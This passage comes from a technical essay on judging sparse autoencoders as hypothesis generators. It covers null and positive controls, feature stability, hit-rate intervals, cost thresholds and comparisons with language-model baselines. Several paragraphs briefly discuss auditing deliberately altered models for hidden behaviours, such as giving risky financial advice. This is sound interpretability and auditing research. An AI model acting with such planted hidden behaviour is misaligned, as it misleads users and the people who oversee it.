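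The team then took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE and removed them one at a time. If a feature contributes specifically to predicting its concept, removing it should hurt predictions of that token more than other predictions. The score is

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

where $\Delta L_C$ is the increase in the model's prediction error where the concept comes next, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ is the increase elsewhere, and SE is the standard error of the difference. A feature passes if $S$ is above 1.96 and $\Delta L_C$ is positive. As matched controls, the team removed three other features of the same SAE that fired about as often and as strongly but had different concepts, and measured the effect on the original feature's concept.

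The table below gives the results for 405 of the 600 features. Of the rest, 191 had a concept that was too rare in the last part of the text, and four had no suitable match. The last two columns show positive controls, in which the team removed the direction that most raises the score of the concept's token, according to the model's gradient.

| Model and layer | Features | Enriched features that pass | Matched controls that pass | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong sign |
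|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| All | 405 | 0.45 | 0.005 | | |

Enriched features passed far more often than matched ones, so enrichment is informative. But although the first test rejected every null control, more than half of the features that passed it failed the second.

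Some of the failures come from the choice of intervention. When the team amplified features where they were normally silent, 65% of the 405 helped predict their concept, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The amplification test had no matched controls, so an unknown part of that increase may be false passes.

The contrast between 0.45 and 0.005 is also slightly exaggerated, because an enriched feature had to pass one test, while its matched controls counted as a pass only if at least two of the three passed. Using only the first control for each feature gives a rate of 0.02, close to the 0.025 expected by chance at a threshold of 1.96.

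Counting the 191 untestable features as failures would matter more, lowering the overall pass rate from 0.45 to 0.31. For 118 of them, the concept was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article and never in the test text.

The team fixed its main comparison in writing before the first run with matched controls. That run gave 0.46 against 0.07. After seeing this result, the team changed the definition of a concept, the way it removed features and the number of controls, among other things. The final figures are therefore partly exploratory, but the large gap appeared both before and after these changes.

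### Correcting a hit rate for the test's errors

With both kinds of control, a researcher can estimate how many candidates are real. Let $s$ be the true share of real candidates, $a$ the false-pass rate and $d$ the detection rate. Real candidates make up $s$ of the list and pass at rate $d$. Empty ones make up $1 - s$ and pass at rate $a$. The observed hit rate is then

$$h = s\,d + (1 - s)\,a$$

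and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{h - a}{d - a}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For layer 4 of Pythia-160M, $h$ is 0.24, $a$ is 0 and $d$ is 0.79, so $s$ is 0.24/0.79, or about 0.30. By this estimate, about 30% of the enriched features in that layer have the claimed effect, compared with the 24% that passed.

The estimate assumes that real features are as easy to detect as the positive controls. They are probably harder, because the team chose the control directions for their effect on the concept and computed them from the same text it used for the test. If the test detects only half of the real features, the true share is 0.48. The estimate also assumes that empty features pass as often as the matched controls. The second assumption matters less, since setting $a$ to 0.02 changes the result only to 0.29. Finally,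 the formula treats every feature as either real or empty, though effects vary in size. It also treats the three rates as exact, when each comes from fewer than 100 features.

In the other layer of Pythia-160M, the formula gives 0.54. For Pythia-410M it gives 1.05 in layer 16 and 8 in layer 8, but a share can't exceed 1. In both Pythia-410M layers, the enriched features passed more often than the positive controls. Removing the control direction in layer 8 nearly always had the opposite of the intended effect, so the controls there were faulty, and their 7% detection rate can't show how sensitive the test is. The team relied on positive controls only for Pythia-160M, which is reasonable, but it used the same score to decide which controls were valid and to count how many were detected. This tends to inflate the detection rate.

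A result above 1 is a useful warning. But even when the result is below 1, the correction is unstable if $d$ is close to $a$. If they differ by only 0.1, an error of 0.03 in the hit rate becomes an error of 0.3 in the estimated share.

### SAEs with random parts

Null controls can also test an SAE as a whole. If the usual scores measure what an SAE has learned, an SAE that could not learn much should score badly. Korznikov and colleagues built three kinds of these limited SAEs. In the first, each feature's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns. In the second, the encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely determines what each feature responds to. In the third, which they call soft-frozen, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

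The partly random SAEs did nearly as well as the fully trained ones. When a language model used the feature labels to predict which texts activate a feature, it was right 87% of the time for the partly random SAEs and 90% for the fully trained ones, compared with 50% for guessing. On a test of editing one fact about a city without changing others, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

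The comparison uses the best random SAE on each measure, which gives the random SAEs an advantage. Among them, the SAE with frozen directions did best at probing but scored only about 0.56 on editing, where the soft-frozen SAE did best. Across three seeds, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can still learn a lot. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, nearly every target is almost at right angles to a direction's starting value, so a direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target. This freedom explains only part of the result, though. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of at most about 0.3 with a target, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

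The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for labels, because a label describes when a feature fires. Only about 30% of its features had labels that were more than 70% accurate. The other two kinds of SAE could still learn when their features fire, so their clear labels are less surprising.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of them. In the largest model, labels scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones, but in small models they scored better with trained weights. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word's usual vector. Label scores then fell almost to chance, so the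 test can detect features that have no consistent link to the text.

Features from a random network can get clear labels because the network still receives real text and processes the same word in a similar way each time. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, at every layer. In trained models, features in later layers depended less on particular tokens. They argue that a high average label score can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from them.

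Suppose 85% of features from a trained model and 80% from an untrained one have clear labels. Seeing a clear label would then raise the probability that a feature came from the trained model from 50% to about 52%. The score is nearly worthless as evidence of what the model learned, but it is still evidence that the label describes when the feature fires. That may be enough for a hypothesis about headlines. If a feature from an untrained network fires on the word "free", the word is really in the headline and may really attract clicks. An SAE trained on an untrained network is unlikely to produce a hypothesis about anything as abstract as surprise, though, so it would be an informative baseline for generating hypotheses.

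### Features that change with the seed

A feature may also depend on the SAE's random starting values. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only those values. For each of the 16,384 features in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose direction matched it with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them and 10% in at most 5%.

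Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. SAEs trained with the older penalty on activations had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the model's activations less accurately. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although label scores could still be high. Checking whether features reappear therefore detects a failure that can't be seen from label scores.

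Stability also depends on how many features may be active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three settings of this number. With 64 active, 64% of features had a match in both other runs. The share fell to 56% with 128 active and to 3% with 256. The last setting is hardly sparse, since each activation vector has only 512 entries, and most of its features almost never fired.

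*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* is more optimistic, arguing that SAEs recover common concepts first and add rarer ones as they grow. In its experiments on text embeddings, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. Between 26% and 59% had a match in an SAE trained on a different kind of text. These comparisons change the SAE's size or data, not just the seed, but the results agree with those of Gerasimov and colleagues more than the tone of the two papers suggests, because both found a large core of recurring features.

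An SAE's reconstruction and probing scores can stabilize with much less training data than its features need. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction and probing scores were already close to the reference's, but in one type of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched those in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Some of the remaining difference would probably persist with equal data, since SAEs trained on identical data can still learn different features.

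Two features that point in the same direction may have different effects when removed. In Li's experiments on image models, removing a feature's counterpart in a second SAE reproduced the original effect for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and SAE width. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the original effect. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, so a lenient test does not explain the passes. But in the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching weights failed. Lim and colleagues found better agreement in a language model, where matched features mostly fired on the same tokens, but they did not compare the effects of removing them.

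### What the loss of a feature costs

A claim about headlines is no weaker if the feature that suggested it is missing from another SAE, because the test doesn't use the feature. Finding the feature again isn't evidence for the claim either. All the SAEs in a project are trained on the same exploration headlines, so if surprising headlines did well there by luck, every SAE with a surprise feature will make it look as if surprise raises clicks.

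The main problem with relying on a single run is that it misses hypotheses. If a feature for some concept appears in 75% of runs, one run misses it a quarter of the time, but two independent runs both miss it only one time in 16. If the feature appears in only 5% of runs, five runs find it 23% of the time and twenty runs find it 64% of the time. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about 1,600 features in each SAE were at least this rare, so each new run would add many candidates that the earlier runs lacked.

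Many of these candidates would be dull. Unstable features fired less than half as often as stable ones, and 39% of their labels mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features also hurt reconstruction much less than removing stable ones. An editor can do little with a hypothesis about word fragments. Losing such hypotheses would matter more to someone looking for faults in a dataset, since the full stops that separated human from AI texts in Kantamneni and colleagues' study were this kind of surface detail.

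Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, but that each SAE divides the region differently, as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. Unstable features are therefore not simply noise, and when one is missing from a second run, a feature with a related but different label may have taken its place.

For a small SAE like the one with 256 headline features, training three or five versions takes little compute, and I think it is worth doing. The analyst can pool their features and merge near-duplicates before choosing what to test, since a single true concept could otherwise count as three hits. Searching the pooled features also adds comparisons, which matters for any p-value computed from the exploration data. Retraining may be impossible for a large SAE that someone else trained, but Lim and colleagues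 could predict which features were stable from six statistics of a single run, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's nearest neighbours were to it in direction. Features with closer neighbours were more likely to reappear in other runs.

To claim that a model has a component for harmful requests, a researcher should find the feature's counterparts in SAEs trained from other seeds, remove those too, and report how often refusals fall by a similar amount.

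## Measuring hit rate and yield, and setting the bar

Once a team knows its test's error rates, it can count how many of an SAE's hypotheses hold up. The team should record five counts. A hypothesis counts as generated when the SAE and the labelling step produce it, and as tested when the team commits to a confirmatory test of it. It counts as confirmed if it passes that test, new if people who know the field did not expect it, and useful if someone acts differently because of it.

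### The chain of counts

Suppose that 12 of the 40 registered headline hypotheses pass and 10 turn out to be too rare to test. The editors had expected seven of the 12 that passed, and they change how they write headlines because of two of the other five.

| Count | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 confirmed | 30 that got a verdict | 40% |
| 12 confirmed | 40 registered | 30% |
| 12 confirmed | 256 features in the SAE | 5% |
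| 5 confirmed and new | 40 registered | 13% |
| 2 useful | 40 registered | 5% |

All five rates are correct, but the hit rate is the 30%, which counts every registered hypothesis. The 5% rate, which counts all features, is of little use because nobody claimed that every feature affects clicks.

Merging features also changes the denominator of the hit rate. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) compares two collections of text by taking up to 200 features whose firing frequency differs most between them. A language model then condenses these into a short list of hypotheses. If the list has ten entries and eight pass, the hit rate is 80%, although 200 features went in. Merging removes duplicates, but it can also make a hypothesis so broad that it passes easily. The model can return fewer hypotheses than the maximum and is prompted to rate its confidence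 in each. Testing only the high-confidence hypotheses will probably give a higher hit rate from the same SAE.

The rule for choosing features matters just as much. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* first ranked features by how often they fired, and every feature at the top had "the" as its main token. Ranking by selectivity instead gave features whose tokens occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for an intervention. The paper settled on ranking by enrichment. Between 605 and 1,453 features per SAE cleared the threshold, and the paper tested the top 150. The 45% pass rate on the removal test therefore applies to the most enriched features, and the rate among the others could be quite different.

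"Confirmed" needs a definition too. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for differences in behaviour between two language models. They gave each hypothesis two scores on held-out prompts. Its frequency is the share of prompts on which a judge sees the behaviour at all, and its accuracy is the share of those on which the predicted model shows it more. Earlier work had used a single score, which in these terms is

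$$\text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always in the predicted model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt and in the predicted model 55% of the time. With 500 prompts, the first hypothesis is right 50 times out of 50, which would essentially never happen by luck. The second is right 275 times out of 500, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 1.4% of the time. Only the first passes a threshold of 0.00125. A team should set its minimum frequency and accuracy before the test, because some people care about rare differences and others about slight ones.

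### Intervals for small counts

Most follow-up studies test a few dozen hypotheses at most, so their hit rates are imprecise. If $\hat p$ is the observed rate among $n$ hypotheses, the Wilson interval runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly with small counts. For 3 hits out of 14, it starts slightly below zero.

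| Hits | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| 3 of 14 | 21% | 8–48% |
| 9 of 20 | 45% | 26–66% |
| 12 of 40 | 30% | 18–45% |
| 45 of 100 | 45% | 36–55% |

Hit rates of 9 out of 20 for one SAE and 3 out of 14 for another are weak evidence that the first is twice as good, because a direct comparison gives a p-value of about 0.16.

Even these intervals are too narrow for predicting how an SAE will do on a new dataset. Their calculation assumes the hypotheses are independent, but 20 hypotheses about one news site share the same headlines and readers. Movva and colleagues confirmed 45 of 60 hypotheses, but these came from only three datasets, so the sample size for a claim about datasets in general is closer to three than to 60.

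### Why a high hit rate can mislead

Some of Movva and colleagues' example hypotheses are hard to imagine failing, such as that reviews mentioning plans to return to the restaurant have higher ratings, or that Republican speeches discuss illegal immigration more. Confirming them is a useful sign that the method works, but a generator that produced only hypotheses like these could have a hit rate near 100% without adding to anyone's knowledge.

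A strict filter can also raise the hit rate while reducing the number of true discoveries. Suppose an SAE generates 100 hypotheses, 30 of them true, and 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones pass the test. If the team tests all 100, about 28 pass, 24 of them true. If it tests only the ten that look strongest, and nine of those are true, about seven pass. The hit rate rises from 28% to over 70%, but the number of true discoveries falls from 24 to seven.

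A hit rate doesn't count true hypotheses that the generator never proposed. To count them, researchers need data for which they already know the true hypotheses. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes five synthetic tasks with such data, alongside seven tasks with real data, and tests six methods of generating hypotheses with four language models. As the synthetic tasks got harder, performance fell, and the best combinations of model and method recovered only 38.8% of the true hypotheses. A method could recover that few and still have a perfect hit rate. Movva and colleagues also used synthetic data, and their SAE method beat the others by at least 0.06 in F1, a score that also falls when a method misses true hypotheses.

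Kempf and colleagues compared an SAE with a method based on a language model, using two language models that other researchers had deliberately altered. Both methods detected that one model had learned to give risky financial advice, but neither detected that the other had learned to assume its user was a woman. Both still produced hypotheses about this second model that described real differences, such as shorter and less detailed answers. A reader who didn't know what the training was for might have thought the search had succeeded.

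When Kempf and colleagues looked into the miss, they found that none of the answers they collected stated the model's assumption. Few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to come up. No method that uses only those answers could have found it, so the miss is little evidence about which method is better. Anyone who plants an effect should first check that a direct test can detect it in the data the generators will be given.

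The overlap between two generators gives a rough estimate of how many true hypotheses both missed. Suppose an SAE finds 12 true hypotheses and a prompted language model finds 10, with 6 in common. The language model found half of the SAE's 12. If it also found half of all the true hypotheses, there are about 20. The two generators found 16 between them, so both missed about 4. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch. For hypotheses, the estimate is usually too low, because a concept that is hard for one generator to find is often hard for the other. The planted assumption about women is an extreme case, since neither method found it and their overlap could not have shown that it was missing.

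### When a test pays for itself

How high a hit rate needs to be depends on what a test costs and what a hit is worth. If a test costs $c$, a hit is worth $V$ and the chance of a hit is $p$, the average gain from one test is $pV - c$. Testing pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{V}$$

For a cheap test, suppose a language model annotates 4,000 headlines for $2 and the analyst's time on the regression costs $10. If a useful hit is worth $600 to the news site, the break-even rate is 12/600, or 2%. Only useful hits earn the $600, so the relevant rate is the 5% in the table rather than the 30%, and it is still above break-even.

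The SAE itself also costs something. If training and labelling cost $F$ and the team runs $n$ tests, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{c + F/n}{V}$$

If $F$ is $1,000 and the team runs 40 tests, the break-even rate is about 6%, and the project loses money because its two useful hits bring in $1,200 while the SAE and the tests cost $1,480. With 200 tests, the break-even rate falls to 2.8%. To justify running that many, the team would have to expect the later hypotheses to be nearly as good as the first 40, which is optimistic if it tested the strongest ones first.

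False passes raise the bar further if people act on them. If 4% of tests pass a false hypothesis and each false pass wastes $300 of the editors' effort, the average loss is $12 per test. The test itself also costs $12, so the break-even rate, before counting the cost of the SAE, doubles to 4%.

A laboratory test can cost much more. Peng and colleagues mention a study in which researchers trained SAEs on models of proteins and found features that predict whether a protein withstands heat. Suppose that making and heating new proteins to check one such pattern costs $20,000, and that a confirmed pattern is worth $100,000 to a company. Testing then breaks even if it confirms 20% of the hypotheses. If only 10% are true, testing 100 of them costs $2 million and brings in at most $1 million.

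A cheap first test can make this project profitable. Suppose the company can check each pattern against existing measurements for $100, and the check passes 80% of true patterns and 10% of false ones. Of the 100 patterns, eight true and nine false ones go on to the laboratory. Nearly half of the 17 are true, well above the break-even rate. The two rounds cost $350,000 and, if the laboratory makes no mistakes, bring in $800,000. The first round loses two true patterns, but that loss is worth accepting here.

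Drug researchers routinely work with far lower hit rates. In 2002, Thompson Doman, Brian Shoichet and colleagues described two searches for molecules that block PTP1B, an enzyme involved in diabetes. A robotic screen of about 400,000 compounds found 85 hits, a rate of 0.021%. At an assumed cost of $1 per compound, each hit would cost about $4,700, a small sum for a possible starting point for a drug. In the other search, the researchers used a computer to predict which of 235,000 compounds would fit the enzyme, then tested 365 of them. By the same standard, 127 were hits, a rate of 35%.

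The second method had a hit rate about 1,700 times as high as the first. But the two lists of hits were very different, perhaps partly because the compounds came from different collections. A company that had already run one search could therefore still learn something from the other.

### Hits that other generators miss

Break-even only shows that testing an SAE's hypotheses is better than doing nothing. If a prompted language model finds the same hypotheses at lower cost, the SAE is unnecessary, however high its hit rate. The SAE should be judged by how many confirmed hypotheses it adds to those that the baseline generators find, at equal cost.

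In the overlap example, the SAE added six hypotheses to the language model's ten, but the team spent extra money on it. The team could have spent the same money running the language model again with a different prompt or sample of headlines. The SAE has no advantage if that second run also adds six hypotheses, but it is worth having if the run adds only two, even if the SAE's overall hit rate is lower than the language model's.

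The SAE may be cheaper than a language-model baseline. Movva and colleagues report that their method was more than ten times faster and cheaper than recent methods based on language models, and about as cheap as BERTopic, a common topic model. One pass through an SAE gives the activation of every feature on a text, while a language model that checks candidate concepts directly needs a call for each text and concept, or 2.56 million calls for 256 concepts and 10,000 texts. But a baseline can instead read the texts, propose 20 concepts and check only those. Language models also keep getting cheaper and better, so a comparison from early 2025 may not hold for a current model.

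### A trial with five generators

To measure the SAE's contribution, researchers could give the same exploration data and the same amount of computing and human time to five hypothesis generators: an SAE, a prompted language model, a topic model, raw neurons and random features. They would then test every generator's hypotheses in the same way on held-out data.

The language model baseline has to be strong. Movva and colleagues note that a model can read only a limited number of examples at once, which makes simple prompting hard to scale. Kempf and colleagues' baseline avoids this problem by having a language model describe the differences within each pair of texts separately. A program then groups similar descriptions, and the model sums up each group as one hypothesis. The method discards groups in which fewer than 65% of the descriptions point in the same direction. This baseline did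 about as well overall as the SAE.

The topic model groups headlines by subject, and a language model labels each group. This method takes little compute and is familiar to social scientists, but it will probably miss concepts that cut across subjects, such as surprise.

Raw neurons would once have looked like a weak opponent. Neurons here are the units inside a language model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's. In October, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in one open model have one main job, while warning that the number depends on where one sets the thresholds. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a trial should treat positive and negative firing as separate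 candidates.)

The November work goes further. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, which a judge could use to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison was with random text, which is easy to tell apart. A harder test would use similar passages on which the neuron does not fire. More relevant to discovery, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in altered models. Neurons require no extra training, so an SAE has to do better than they do to justify training it.

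Neurons have drawbacks too, one of which is that an analyst using a large model may have many more candidates to search. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured, for 23 open models, how many neurons each model needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

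Labels can also miss what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the word "John" to answers about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires leaves out the name. For hypotheses about a model's behaviour, the labelling step should therefore use what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire, though what makes it fire is enough for hypotheses about headlines.

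The SAE and the neurons must come from the same language model, or the trial will partly compare two models. Movva and colleagues' main SAEs are unsuitable because they use embeddings from a closed model whose neurons outsiders can't see. Peng and colleagues report that the SAE did better than choosing directly among the numbers in those embeddings, but those numbers are the model's final output, not its neurons.

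Random features show how much the selection and labelling steps can find without a trained SAE. Even a random direction responds to some texts more than others, and a capable language model may find a sensible concept in the difference. Random features can be made as in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), which replaced an SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width (131,072 features) and set a single threshold so that about as many features fired per token on average as in the SAE (122.6 against 127.8).

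The averages matched, but the random features fired unevenly. The median token activated only 50 of them, and 11% of the features never fired in the sample. A fairer control would give each random feature its own threshold, so that it fires as often as an SAE feature.

Such a control can change which method researchers use. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) studies a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. The researchers trained SAEs on the network and on two null controls, and the usual quality scores did not distinguish the real network from the controls. For the part of the network that represents whole jets, the SAE features replicated no better than the controls' features, so the researchers used a different method there.

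Blinding takes several steps. Kempf and colleagues found that the SAE tended to produce hypotheses about specific tokens, such as more use of "pipe (|) and hyphen (-) characters", while the language model described tables. They had a language model put all hypotheses into the same format without changing their meaning. Their judge did not know the predicted direction of each hypothesis, and a program randomly swapped the order of the two answers. The trial could do the same and replace the generators' names with codes until the tests are finished. If two generators propose the same concept, the team should test it once and credit both.

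People who know the field should judge novelty before anyone sees the results, because almost any result can seem obvious afterwards. A panel of editors could read the pooled list in random order and predict whether each hypothesis will pass. A confirmed hypothesis counts as new if fewer than half of the panel expected it to pass. Kempf and colleagues instead had three language models rate how interesting each hypothesis would be if true. This is much cheaper, but the "harmful advice" hypothesis averaged only 2.67 out of 5, and an auditor would probably have rated it higher.

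The data should also be unpublished. A recent language model may have been trained on the papers about the Upworthy headlines, including the one that reported the surprise hypothesis, and could repeat their findings without discovering anything.

### How many hypotheses the trial needs

Suppose that 45% of the SAE's hypotheses and 25% of a baseline's would pass. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number needed from each generator is

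$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. With 0.45 and 0.25, the numerator is about 3.52 and the denominator 0.04, so $n$ is about 90. With only 20 hypotheses from each generator, the trial would detect this difference about one time in four.

| Rates to tell apart | Hypotheses per generator |
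|---|---|
| 55% and 25% | 41 |
| 45% and 25% | 89 |
| 35% and 25% | 329 |
| 20% and 10% | 199 |

The last row matters most for the comparative bar. Hypotheses that pass, are new and are missing from the language model's first list will be a small share of any generator's output. The trial needs about 200 hypotheses from each generator to detect that the SAE adds them at a rate of 20% when a second run of the language model adds them at 10%. The other comparisons are secondary unless the team enlarges the trial to correct for multiple comparisons.

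With five generators and a second run of the language model, the trial has 1,200 hypotheses to test, or somewhat fewer after merging duplicates. Testing them by annotation at $12 each costs about $14,000. Testing them in a laboratory at $20,000 each would cost $24 million. The comparison is practical when researchers can test hypotheses by annotation. A laboratory would have to rely on the results of annotation trials or settle for a much rougher comparison.

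The 200 hypotheses should come from several datasets, for example 20 from each of ten. Because the team runs every generator on every dataset, it can compare them within each one. If the SAE and a baseline were equally good and never tied, the SAE would beat the baseline on at least nine of the ten datasets about 1% of the time. A large advantage for the SAE on two datasets and none on the other eight would suggest that SAEs suit certain kinds of data.

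The team can also plant five effects in each dataset, in both the exploration and test data, and leave them out of the other counts. With 50 planted effects in total, a generator that finds 20 has found 40%, with an interval of 28–54%. That is narrow enough to reveal a large difference in the share of effects that the generators miss. However, the people who choose the planted concepts tend to pick ones that are easy to name, which may favour the language model.

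### Results for and against the SAE

The random-encoder study is a good example of setting a rule in advance. The paper would keep its title if the SAE was significantly ahead of the random features on at least 12 of 16 measures. If the random features came within noise of the SAE on at least eight, the researchers would describe their contribution differently. The SAE won. A similar rule for the trial could use the difference between the SAE's rate of added hits and each rival's, with a 95% interval.

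| Rival | Counts for the SAE | Counts against the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Second run of the language model | The whole interval is above zero. | The interval reaches zero or below, and its upper end is under 10 points. |
| Topic model | As above | As above |
| Raw neurons | As above | As above |
| Random features | As above | As above |

Any other interval leaves the comparison unresolved. The 10-point limit is the smallest advantage the trial can reliably detect. A team that cares about a 5-point advantage needs a larger trial.

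The SAE may well beat some rivals but not others. If it beats the language model but not the neurons, looking inside a model is a good way to find hypotheses but doesn't require training an SAE. If it doesn't beat the random features, the selection and labelling steps are responsible for its hits. If it has the highest hit rate but adds no more new hits than the second run of the language model, it is good at finding what editors already know, which counts against it as a discovery tool.

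If the SAE loses to the language model but finds many planted effects that the language model missed, it might still be worth running for an audit, where a single missed fault can have serious consequences. An editor looking for ideas would do better without it. The team would need to register this exception before the trial and specify how many effects count as "many".

A comparison with today's language models can also become outdated. If the team keeps some datasets unpublished, it can repeat the trial when a stronger model or a better SAE appears.

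## What follow-up studies have found

Each published follow-up study covers only part of such a trial. Most compare an SAE with one to three other hypothesis generators and use a language model to test the hypotheses. Almost every study defines a confirmed hypothesis differently.

### HypotheSAEs and its rivals

SAEs did best in the study by Movva and colleagues, who call their method HypotheSAEs. The method, which produced the surprise feature, trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects the features that predict the outcome, and labels them. The researchers took 20 hypotheses from each of three datasets: the Upworthy headlines, restaurant reviews and US Congress speeches.

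They also ran BERTopic (the topic model mentioned earlier), NLParam and HypoGeniC on the same data. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model for hypotheses using examples with their outcomes, then prompts it again with examples that the current hypotheses get wrong. A hypothesis passed if its concept significantly predicted the outcome on held-out texts, in a regression that also included the method's other 19 concepts.

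| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The lead is large for headlines and fairly small for reviews. Many of the rival hypotheses that failed may still be true, because the regression rewards variety. If a generator offers five versions of one true idea, they all explain the same clicks, so few of them pass. On the reviews, HypoGeniC's hypotheses together explained 78% of the variation in ratings, against 76% for HypotheSAEs, even though fewer of HypoGeniC's passed. Movva and colleagues reply that HypoGeniC's strongest hypotheses nearly restate the task, for example that reviews expressing disappointment with the meal have low ratings.

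The comparison favored the rival methods in some ways. Each could use up to 50 times as much money and running time as HypotheSAEs, and HypoGeniC had up to 20,000 training texts, whereas its developers had used 200. But HypoGeniC ran with its default model, GPT-4o-mini, while HypotheSAEs used the larger GPT-4o to write its labels. Using the weaker model may well have made HypoGeniC's hypotheses worse.

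To see how much the SAE itself contributed, the researchers kept the labelling the same and replaced the SAE with the raw numbers of the embedding, a compressed version of the embedding, or a small network with 20 units trained to predict the outcome. The best replacement produced 30 confirmed hypotheses out of 60, compared with 45 for the SAE. Thirty is still more than any of the three rival methods produced, so some of HypotheSAEs' lead over them comes from how it selects and labels features. The gap between 45 and 30 is the best published evidence that training an SAE adds something. Its p-value would be about 0.005 if the hypotheses were independent, but they come from only three datasets. The SAE's features were also easier to label accurately, with a mean F1 of 0.84 compared with 0.64 for the best replacement.

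Three researchers in computational science then rated the headline and speech hypotheses that had passed. By majority vote, they judged 23 of the SAE's 30 both helpful and interpretable. BERTopic had the second-highest count, with seven of 11, so the rates (77% and 64%) are much closer than the counts.

### Hypotheses that add to earlier findings

Movva and colleagues also checked whether their hypotheses added anything to earlier research. A well-known study of the same Congress had listed 300 short phrases that mark a speaker as a Republican or a Democrat. Of the 100 hypotheses the researchers generated about the speeches, 33 were significant, and 28 of those stayed significant when the regression included counts of the phrases. On the headlines, all 15 confirmed hypotheses stayed significant alongside five hypotheses from an earlier study that had used a language model.

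This is good evidence that the concepts carry information the earlier lists lacked, but weaker evidence that they are new, since a concept can be missing from a list of phrases and still be obvious to a political scientist.

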